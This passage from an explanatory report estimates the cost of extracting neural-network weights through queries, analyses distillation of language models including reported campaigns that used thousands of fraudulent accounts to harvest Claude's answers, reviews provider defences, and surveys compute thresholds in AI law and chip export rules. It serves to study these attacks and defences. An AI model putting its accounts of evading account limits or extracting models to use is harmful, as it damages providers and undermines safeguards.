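|---|---|---|
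| Bends | 300,000 | 77 million |
| Memory to store them | 0.5 GB | 30 TB |
| Operations to group them | 6 × 10¹² | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Queries | 1.8 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Operations to answer the queries | 6 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10²⁴ |

If the other layers were no harder, answering the queries for all 126 layers would take about 10²⁷ operations, 27 times as many as training Llama 3.1 405B. Grouping the bends would take about 5 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth as many as answering the queries. These estimates leave out the attacker's other work, such as finding the signs, but the number of queries would probably limit the attack first. At a million queries a second, the attack would take about 475 years.

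Before the faster grouping method, the attacker's computation would have limited the attack. The older method takes about $n^2d^3$ operations, or 3 × 10²⁸ for one layer of the imaginary network. That is about 3,000 times as many as the victim would need to answer the queries for that layer.

Memory adds little to the cost of either method. The 30 terabytes would fit on eight of the 4-terabyte flash cards that Ma and Patterson describe, so the attacker could store results cheaply while waiting for more. Comparing every bend with every other also lets the computer reuse data, much as it does in matrix multiplication. On the attacker's side, ranking these grouping methods by full cost should therefore give the same order as ranking them by operation count.

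The choice of whose hardware to include matters more. Counting only the attacker's grouping would make the attack look about 700 times smaller than the Llama run, but the victim's chips are also busy answering queries. At two bytes per parameter, the imaginary network fits on a single H100, so the chips could answer queries independently with little traffic between them. At 400 trillion operations a second each, they would need about 700 million chip-hours, or $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. The attacker would have to pay for that computing, and the provider would almost certainly notice it.

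Published running times don't reflect how long the queries would take through a rate-limited interface, because the researchers run the victim network themselves. The attack on the second 64-neuron layer averaged about 120,000 queries a second. Through an interface that allowed 100 a second, that layer alone would have taken seven months.

### Numerical precision

The attacks also depend on the numerical precision of the victim network. A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 significant bits, while the common 16-bit formats hold 8 or 11. If the attacker changes an input by one part in a million, a 16-bit network may round the change away. Larger changes are easier to detect in the output but may switch other neurons on or off, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues found even with 64-bit numbers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rejects the polynomial-time attacks for its own targets partly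 because those networks use 16-bit numbers.

Better hardware wouldn't solve this problem for the attacker, because more precise arithmetic can't restore digits that the victim never calculated. If the victim did calculate in 64 bits, each parameter would take four times as much memory and each operation would take longer, so the 700 million chip-hours above would be an underestimate.

### Attacking many models at once

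One table can be used against many cipher keys because the cipher is public, but the bends of a neural network depend on its secret weights, so bends found in one network reveal little about another trained independently. The attacker can reuse the software but must repeat the queries and the grouping for each target, so the work per target stays about the same however many targets there are.

Extracting several models takes less work when they share weights. An attacker who recovers a model once has the weights of every deployed copy. If a company has fine-tuned a model whose original weights are public, an attacker may already know most of what is in the new weights and would only have to find the differences. None of the experiments described here tests that case.

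### How far this is from a language model

Llama 3.1 405B has about 320,000 times as many parameters as the network whose signs Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered. Like most current language models, it also replaces the ReLU with a smooth function, whose slope has no sudden changes. Carlini and colleagues considered ReLU-like functions the only fundamental requirement of their attack, and believed at the time that all leading models used them. Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper lists newer attacks on networks that use some other functions, but none yet works on anything like a language model.

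Another obstacle is that the attacks need to move an input by tiny amounts in any direction, while a user of a language model can only replace one token with another. Attention is a further difficulty because it multiplies together numbers derived from different tokens, so the output wouldn't follow straight lines even if every other part of the model did.

A polynomial-time attack can still be impractical at this scale. The running time of Canales-Martínez and colleagues' sign test grows roughly as the fourth power of a layer's width when the input is equally wide, so going from 64 neurons to 16,384 would multiply the time by about 4 billion. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic in which every operation takes one unit of time, however many digits the numbers have. They expect the required precision to grow only polynomially with the network's size, but a victim model that calculates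 in 16 bits doesn't provide that precision.

Nobody has yet recovered a large model, but that is weak evidence that it can't be done. In 2020, finding the signs in a layer of 256 neurons could require $2^{256}$ attempts; by 2023 it took minutes. Returning only labels seemed to be a defence until 2024. A single paper then used better grouping to make one step of the attack tens of thousands of times faster. Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that fitting even a three-neuron network to a fixed set of examples is NP-complete, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. But as Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out, that result probably doesn't protect a network whose attacker can choose the queries.

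The answers could also contain enough information to determine the weights. Biswas and colleagues note that a label chosen from $K$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 17 bits for one of Llama's 128,000 tokens. At 16 bits each, the model's 405 billion parameters total 6.5 × 10¹² bits, which about 380 billion tokens could in principle carry. Producing that many tokens would take less than one per cent of the operations used in training. But nobody knows how to choose queries whose answers would be that informative, or how to calculate the weights from them.

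## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers

A copier can train a model to do the same job as the original without having the original's exact weights. The usual method is distillation, in which the copier collects many answers from one model (the teacher) and trains another (the student) to give similar ones. Developers already do this with large language models. Whether it saves them money depends on the price of the answers and the other costs of building the student.

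### When a copy is worth making

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, defined success in economic terms. An attack succeeds if the copy is about as accurate as the original and costs less than building a model independently. They divided the cost of a model into collecting data, labelling it and training, but their equation covers only the first two:

$$\text{cost} = n\,(p + c)$$

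Here $n$ is the number of examples, $p$ is the price of labelling one example and $c$ is the cost of collecting it. A copier gets labels from the teacher, so $p$ becomes the price of a query. If the subscript $a$ marks the copier's figures, the attack is worthwhile when

$$n_a\,(p_a + c_a) < n\,(p + c)$$

Shafran and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Anyone can collect such photographs for free, and Amazon's labelling service would label them all for $2,400. One attack generates artificial images but needs 20 million queries, so it's worthwhile only if a query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who has 3,000 of the original images and sends only those breaks even at $0.80 a query.

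The 80-cent break-even price is too high, because a copy trained on 3,000 images is less accurate than the original. With a tenth of the original images, the copy was 79 per cent accurate, compared with 95.5 per cent for the original model. With half of them, it reached 92 per cent. Half the images means 30,000 queries, which lowers the break-even price to 8 cents, only twice what Amazon charges for a label.

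The teacher also provided only labels. Students learned equally fast and did about equally well whether they trained on the teacher's full probabilities, its chosen labels or the correct labels. Unrelated images helped copiers who had few relevant ones, but they helped much less when the researchers altered the teacher to give misleading answers to them. The researchers concluded that people often exaggerate the practical threat, because the copier's costs are comparable to the victim's.

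That conclusion depends on labels being cheap. Shafran and colleagues made an exception for medical data, and language models may be a bigger exception. A label for a language model can be a complete solution to a programming problem, which might take an expert an hour to write. At $50 an hour, a million such solutions would cost $50 million. A teacher model that wrote 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per solution, at an assumed $5 to $25 per million tokens, would produce them for $50,000 to $625,000.

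### The whole bill

Language models also cost far more to train than image classifiers, so the economic test has to include training. In this report's own example calculation, a copier downloads the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and trains it on 20 billion tokens of answers from Llama 3.1 405B. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives 20 billion tokens as the size of a comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open model.

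Each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second while training but runs at a tenth of its peak speed while generating text. The copier tests 20 versions of the student model on 10,000 questions each, and each answer is 10,000 tokens long.

| Item | H100-hours | Who runs the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 7.0 million | Meta |
| Generating the teacher's answers | 45,000 | The teacher's provider |
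| Training the student on the answers | 5,800 | The copier |
| Testing the student | 800 | The copier |

Training the student takes less than a thousandth of the total hardware use, so counting only the student's processor-hours misses almost all of it. Most of the rest goes into the base model. The economic test leaves out the base model because a copier who can download it pays nothing for it, but an estimate of the hardware needed to make such a model from scratch has to include it.

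Generating the teacher's answers takes about eight times as much chip time as training the student, because the teacher is larger and limited memory bandwidth slows the chips when they generate text. The teacher's parameters take up 810 gigabytes of memory, compared with 140 for the student's. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* lists memory footprint as a main factor in the cost of running a model, along with how well the provider can combine requests from different users.

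Thousands of customers use the servers that run the teacher model, so a full-cost calculation should charge the copier for only a share of the servers' memory. The price of a query covers that share and the provider's profit.

The table leaves out the cost of finding good questions, throwing out bad answers and running experiments that fail. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, says finding good questions is often the hardest part. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he puts a typical dataset at around a million prompts and describes training on it as only the start of a long process. Much of the later work is reinforcement learning, which needs the student model's own answers, so distillation doesn't remove that cost.

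### A copy in five minutes

Comparing only training times can make copying appear to require very few resources. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied GraphCLIP, a model with 128 million parameters that took 56 GPU-hours to train. Their copy had 11 million parameters and took five minutes to train, 0.15 per cent of the original's training time.

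GraphCLIP classifies items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. Its graph encoder turns an item and its surroundings into a list of numbers. A text encoder does the same for a description of each possible class, and the model picks the class whose list is most similar to the item's. Xu and colleagues fed items from public datasets to the graph encoder, collected the resulting lists and trained a smaller encoder to reproduce them. They reused the text encoder because models of this kind typically use a public one.

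The copy's accuracy averaged 58 per cent on seven test networks, compared with 62 per cent for the original. An even smaller copy, with 2.9 million parameters and a different design, came within half a percentage point of the original after under two and a half minutes of training.

The ratio of 0.15 per cent doesn't carry over to general language models, partly because GraphCLIP returned a long list of precise numbers for every query, while a language model's interface normally returns only text. The copy also got its knowledge of language from the public text encoder. The five minutes don't include the training of that encoder or, it seems, the time GraphCLIP took to answer the queries.

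GraphCLIP's task is also narrow, so a much smaller encoder could do it nearly as well. A general language model has to write code, answer questions and use tools, and a student a tenth of its size may not be able to match it in all of these. In the Llama example, training the student takes an even smaller share of the base model's chip-hours, 0.08 per cent, but the figure is this low only because the copier starts from a model that Meta has already trained.

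### The campaigns against Claude

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is about companies that allegedly used false accounts to collect answers on a very large scale, against the provider's terms.

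In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

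Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

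Lambert thought distillation had a mixed effect on the Chinese models. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. The Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were large enough to improve a model noticeably, but he doubted that distillation was crucial to their success. Researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and the best teacher is often smaller than the most powerful model available. By August he believed distillation was becoming less important, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

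The reported numbers grew much larger later in the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report names at least seven Chinese companies and attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. It also accuses Moonshot of secretly sending Claude about 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days and giving those customers Claude's answers. If Moonshot kept these exchanges for training, it got realistic questions without having to write them.

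Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. In October, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models.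 IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm this.

### What the answers may have cost

Anthropic's February account gives no token counts or costs. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns reported in February. The table applies his assumption to the other campaigns. The prices of $5 to $25 per million tokens are also assumed, and the bills are this report's own estimates.

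| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Possible bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $7,500–$94,000 |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.2–2.1 million |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $0.7–8.1 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $7.6–94 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | $1.2–14 million |
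| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | $0.6–7.6 million |
| Zhipu, June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.2–2.1 million |

The true bills could fall outside these ranges, and would be far lower if most exchanges were short. Providers also usually charge less for input than for output, and in long coding sessions most tokens may be input that the customer sends repeatedly. Resellers' prices are unknown, and Anthropic says some of the accounts used stolen payment methods.

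Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $800 million at $2 per chip-hour, if each chip ran at the Llama run's average speed. The three campaigns reported in February would together cost 0.1 to 1.3 per cent of that, and Alibaba's would cost 1 to 12 per cent.

Alibaba still had to train its own Qwen models, run its own reinforcement learning and test the results. The answers could save it only the cost of producing similar training data some other way, so these percentages don't mean that it could have had a frontier model for a few per cent of the usual price.

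Answering Alibaba's queries also took time on the provider's hardware, which would not appear in a count of Alibaba's own processor-hours. If Claude needed as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 405B, and every token in the exchanges was generated text, the answers would have taken 3.4 to 8.6 million H100-hours. That is roughly a tenth to a quarter of the chip time Meta used for its whole Llama run. The real figure could be very different, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size.

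### Raising the price

Shafran and colleagues consider a copier defeated if copying costs more than the alternative, even if copying is still possible. The simplest way for a provider to achieve this is to charge more per query. This works well against an attack that needs 20 million queries to copy an image classifier, because even a hundredth of a cent per query nearly wipes out the saving. It works badly against Xu and colleagues' attack, which used just 1,000 queries to make a copy that averaged 67.3 per cent accuracy on three academic networks, compared with 68.0 per cent for the original. Even at a dollar each, those queries would have cost only $1,000.

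Providers would have to raise prices a lot to make copying a language model unprofitable. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges saved it $100 million, each exchange would have to cost at least 66 cents to cancel that saving, or $26 to $66 per million tokens at the lengths Lambert assumed. Honest customers would pay the higher price too, so providers look for ways to make only copiers pay more.

One way to make this copying harder is to limit how much each account can do. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 860 per account. With a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts. That would be inconvenient, but Anthropic reported in February that a single reseller was running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

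Closing accounts quickly may make copying more expensive. Anthropic said in October that it sometimes closed accounts in less than two hours. At Alibaba's peak rate, a copier would get about 70 exchanges from each account in two hours, and would need about 2 million accounts for 151 million exchanges.

A provider can also make each answer less useful for training. Lambert thinks that answers without the teacher's written reasoning are very hard to train on, and Anthropic now tries to block requests that would expose that reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that these measures reduced the amount of reasoning extracted by 90 to 99 per cent. The figure covers only Anthropic's own platform. IBTimes UK cites sources who said the restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI's models.

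Anthropic uses a milder measure for its Fable model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the company as saying that a weaker model answers requests that look like distillation, and that users are told when this happens.

These defences have drawbacks for both honest users and Anthropic. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. Since 24 September, the company has charged for blocked requests in areas where its error rate is that low, so a few honest users may pay for requests that were wrongly blocked. Some developers also had to update their software. Anthropic said it had given up significant revenue by turning distillers away.

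### Puzzles that cost computing time

A provider could make users do some computing before they see an answer, instead of charging them more money. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022). The server sends the user a string of characters, and the user has to find an ending for it that makes the hash of the whole string begin with $k$ zeros. This takes about $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the user's work, but the server can check the result with a single hash.

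The server sets the difficulty of the puzzles by estimating how much each query reveals. An ensemble of 50 or 250 models, each trained on a different part of the data, votes on the answer. The more the models disagree, the more the answer is likely to reveal. The server keeps a running total of these estimates for each user and sends harder puzzles to anyone whose total rises above that of a typical honest user.

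The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, on which the original classifier was 95.6 per cent accurate. The slowdown is the time with puzzles divided by the time without them.

| User | Images sent | Queries | Slowdown | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | Relevant photographs | 9,000 | 1.2 times | – |
| MixMatch attack | Relevant photographs | 8,000 | 1.2 times | 92% |
| Knockoff attack | Photographs of other things | 30,000 | 174 times | 88% |
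| CopyCat attack | Photographs of other things | 30,000 | 174 times | 78% |
| DataFree attack | Artificial images | 20 million | 9 times | 87% |

The puzzles greatly slowed copiers who lacked relevant photographs but barely affected MixMatch, the attack that made the best copy. A copier using MixMatch sends the same kind of images as an honest user, so the server can't tell the two users apart. This agrees with Shafran and colleagues' finding that a copier's success depends mainly on having the right data.

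Even the 174-fold slowdown amounted to only about 24 hours of computing. Copiers could reduce the delay by solving many puzzles at once on different machines. They could also spread their queries over many accounts to keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting a separate difficulty for every query to prevent this, but left testing it to future work.

Honest users waited 3 to 23 per cent longer in the experiments, and the design allows their waiting time to double. The experiments assumed that these users send only the kind of images the classifier was trained on. A real customer with unusual images could be mistaken for someone copying the model and get much harder puzzles. People with slow computers would also wait longer, and the extra computing uses energy.

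Puzzles would be even less practical for large language models, because their answers are already expensive. At $5 per million tokens, an exchange of 10,000 tokens costs 5 cents. If an hour on an ordinary processor core also costs 5 cents, a puzzle would have to occupy a core for an hour to double the cost of that exchange. Charging another 5 cents would deter a copier just as much without making anyone wait, and the provider would get the money.

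## Laws that set limits by operations, memory or bandwidth

Governments mostly decide which AI models to regulate by counting the operations that went into training them. The United States has also used the speed of an AI chip's memory and links to control exports, because NVIDIA kept designing useful chips that stayed within simpler limits.

### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act counts a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) as one of the most advanced, and therefore as a "systemic risk", if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. At the average speed of the Llama 3.1 405B run and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 8 million H100-hours and cost about $16 million.

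The threshold creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the count suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set a lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of text takes roughly this many operations, but a smaller model can exceed the threshold if it is trained on enough data. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³ operations because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, which need six times as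 much memory, but falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10²² operations.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original. If the company can't find out that number for a systemic-risk model, it can use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The copier in the earlier example, who trained Llama 3.1 70B on 20 billion tokens of a larger model's answers, would use about one per cent of the operations this rule allows.

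### What a provider has to count

The European Commission asks providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. If they train on private data that a model generated, they must count the operations used to generate every answer, including the answers they discard. They can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of a teacher model and the recomputation of activations to save memory.

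Suppose a provider trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It then uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to generate 10 trillion tokens of answers, keeps the best tenth and trains on those. The operation counts in this invented case are as follows:

| Work | Operations | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating the answers | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the data are public |
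| Training on the answers kept | 4.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Training the 405B teacher | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Recomputing all activations | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The total is 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. If the provider published the generated data, it could leave the operations that produced it out of the total, because it may be impossible to distinguish such data from other public text. The total for the same model would then be 6.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

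The difference in hardware is even larger. If the chips generate text at a tenth of their peak speed, generating the answers takes about 23 million H100-hours, three times as many as Meta used to train its 70-billion-parameter model. Publishing the data would exclude most of this chip time from the total counted under the law.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, argued for leaving synthetic data out of the count, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it. But the study acknowledged that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data among the things to count. A provider that buys answers from a closed model also doesn't know how many operations each answer took.

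Erben and colleagues also disagreed with the Commission's later approach to combined models. If a developer merged ten models that each took 10²⁵ operations to train into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would count the total, 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, 10²⁵, because combining models adds less capability than training one model for longer. They admitted that a developer could exploit their rule to hide operations.

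### Working out the figure

A provider can calculate its total from the model's parameters and training tokens or from the chips it used, if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two methods differ by about 17 per cent, and Erben and colleagues got a figure in between, 4.06 × 10²⁵, with a formula that includes the long passages. All three figures are well above the 10²⁵ threshold. The 30 per cent margin matters more for totals near the threshold, because a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

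The Commission's version of $6ND$ uses the total number of parameters, which is correct only for dense models. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, this gives 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Counting only the parameters the model uses for each token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

The chip-based method needs an accurate figure for utilisation. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that the H100s used to train a one-billion-parameter model ran at 50 per cent of their peak rate, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the $6ND$ rule, that many operations would require about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the list. The assumed utilisation is probably much too high. Meta averaged only 14 per cent for its 8-billion-parameter model.

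All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't change a provider's legal total.

The provider must estimate the number of operations before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross 10²⁵, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the figure to two significant digits. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, although those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

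### Where to put the line

At 35 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre of 2026, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggested tying the threshold to the largest known run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's operations. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer meet it.

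Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the 10²⁵ threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The National Law Review reported that amendments to the Act in July did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

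California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use the higher figure of 10²⁶ operations. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

There is also an argument for lowering thresholds, because as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, and increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The right direction depends on whether a regulator wants to examine every model above a certain level of ability or only the few most capable.

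### Rules that describe the machine

President Biden's executive order of 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second and whose machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second.

About 101,000 H100s, running at their peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, would reach the order's limit of 10²⁰ operations a second. The order didn't specify a number format, and in 8-bit arithmetic half as many chips would be enough. Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100s, was therefore just below the limit if operations are counted in 16-bit arithmetic, but at nearly twice the limit if they are counted in 8-bit.

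At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster a quarter of that size would take about four months, so its owner could train a reportable model without having a reportable cluster. The cluster rule was still useful because it applied before anyone had decided what to train.

The condition on network speed made sense because chips on slow links are much less useful for training. But Park and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter model over links of exactly 100 gigabits a second, which would not have met the condition. A developer could also have kept each site below the limit and trained across several sites using methods that exchange data less often.

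Proposals for international agreements use similar limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. These four ban training runs above totals that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals both set the ban at 10²⁷ and also limit the rate, to 10¹⁹ operations a second in Miotti's and 10²⁰ in Aguirre's. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run would take eight years to reach the banned total at Miotti's limit and about 290 days at Aguirre's. The rate limit gives inspectors time to notice a run before it reaches the total.

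### Chip exports since 2022

Export officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak arithmetic rate multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. They can't count training operations because they have to decide about the chip before anyone uses it. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second in 16 bits and 2,000 trillion in 8 bits scores 16,000 either way, so TPP avoids much of the ambiguity about precision that affects the European count.

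In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The A100 met both conditions. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic units as the A100 and H100 but links of 400 gigabytes a second.

The H800's slower links would lengthen a six-second step of the Llama run by at most about a tenth, because moving partial results within a server would take 1.2 seconds per step instead of half a second. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s.

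In October 2023, the government dropped the condition on links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. The new rule covered the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card with very slow links. The government also began to restrict chips with lower scores if they had a high performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have divided a powerful processor into several small chips, each below the limit, and let the buyer combine them.

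| Chip | TPP | Memory, GB/s | Links, GB/s | Restricted from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,040 | 600 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 | October 2023 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,288 | 1,008 | 64 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | April 2025 |

NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule, which set no limits on memory. The chip has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic rate but faster memory. Matching the arithmetic rate of an H100 training cluster would take nearly seven times as many H20s. Memory speed matters more for generating text, however. Sixteen H20s could read all the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B in about 13 milliseconds, compared with 15 for sixteen H100s, so a single user would get answers slightly faster from the H20s.

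Rules about processors also didn't stop Chinese companies such as Huawei from designing their own and pairing them with foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024, the US government restricted exports of the stacks themselves, but not of stacks already inside a permitted chip such as the H20. In April 2025, it told NVIDIA that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two.

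The next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), relaxed the controls on 15 January. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. Officials now consider applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and they normally refuse the rest.

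Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP score of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is close to both limits, at 20,800 and 6,000. NVIDIA's newer B300 is far over the TPP limit, at more than 50,000, because TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest result, 4-bit in this case. The memory limit would also stop NVIDIA from repeating the H20 design with newer memory. Eight stacks of HBM3E, the number on a B100, have a nominal bandwidth of about 10,000 gigabytes a second, which exceeds the limit however little arithmetic the chip can do.

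Exporters must report a chip's link bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in its package, but the rule sets no maximum for either. A designer could therefore try to add fast memory that the chip reaches through its links. Traffic to that memory doesn't count towards the limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second if the exporter counts it as link bandwidth. Officials could still refuse to license such a chip.

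Buyers can combine many chips that each meet the per-chip limit, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted quantities. For each product, the total score of the chips exported to China can be at most half the total score of those shipped to American customers. If NVIDIA had sold a million H200s in the United States, up to 500,000 could go to China. At 35 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, nearly three times the total for Grok 4.

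### One number or several

Operation counts are useful for finding large trained models partly because they are easy to estimate in advance. Erben and colleagues point out that outsiders can also check them against a developer's chips, and that limits based on them mostly apply to companies with enough money to comply. They concluded that other measures known before release are worse on these points.

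A full-cost threshold would be harder to apply. The provider would first have to choose its cluster, and the total would change if it moved the same run to newer chips. Regulators would also have to decide how to weigh a gigabyte of memory or a metre of cable against a processor. For dense models on good clusters, this extra work would rarely change which models rank as the largest.

Critics object that operation counts are a poor guide to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between the two "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". The paper also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than one per cent of the computation of pre-training, yet can change what a model does. CERRE (2025), a regulation think tank, argues that a threshold in operations also favours some technologies over others.

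The most serious gap is the computation a model uses when answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the European, American and British thresholds it compared counts this computation. Ansari suggests that by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers, a developer might get abilities from 10²⁴ training operations that would otherwise take 10²⁶. Such a model would be well below the European threshold, but each answer would take far more memory and chip time.

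*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined score, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and computation per answer. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the computation would get the same score if it used a hundred times more per answer. But the weights are hard to justify, and a provider can't know before release how much computation customers will spend on each answer.

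Laws could also measure abilities directly. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming to identify the most capable models. This would identify a capable model that needed few operations, but only after training. Developers can also raise test scores by training on similar problems, as Meta did with school mathematics.

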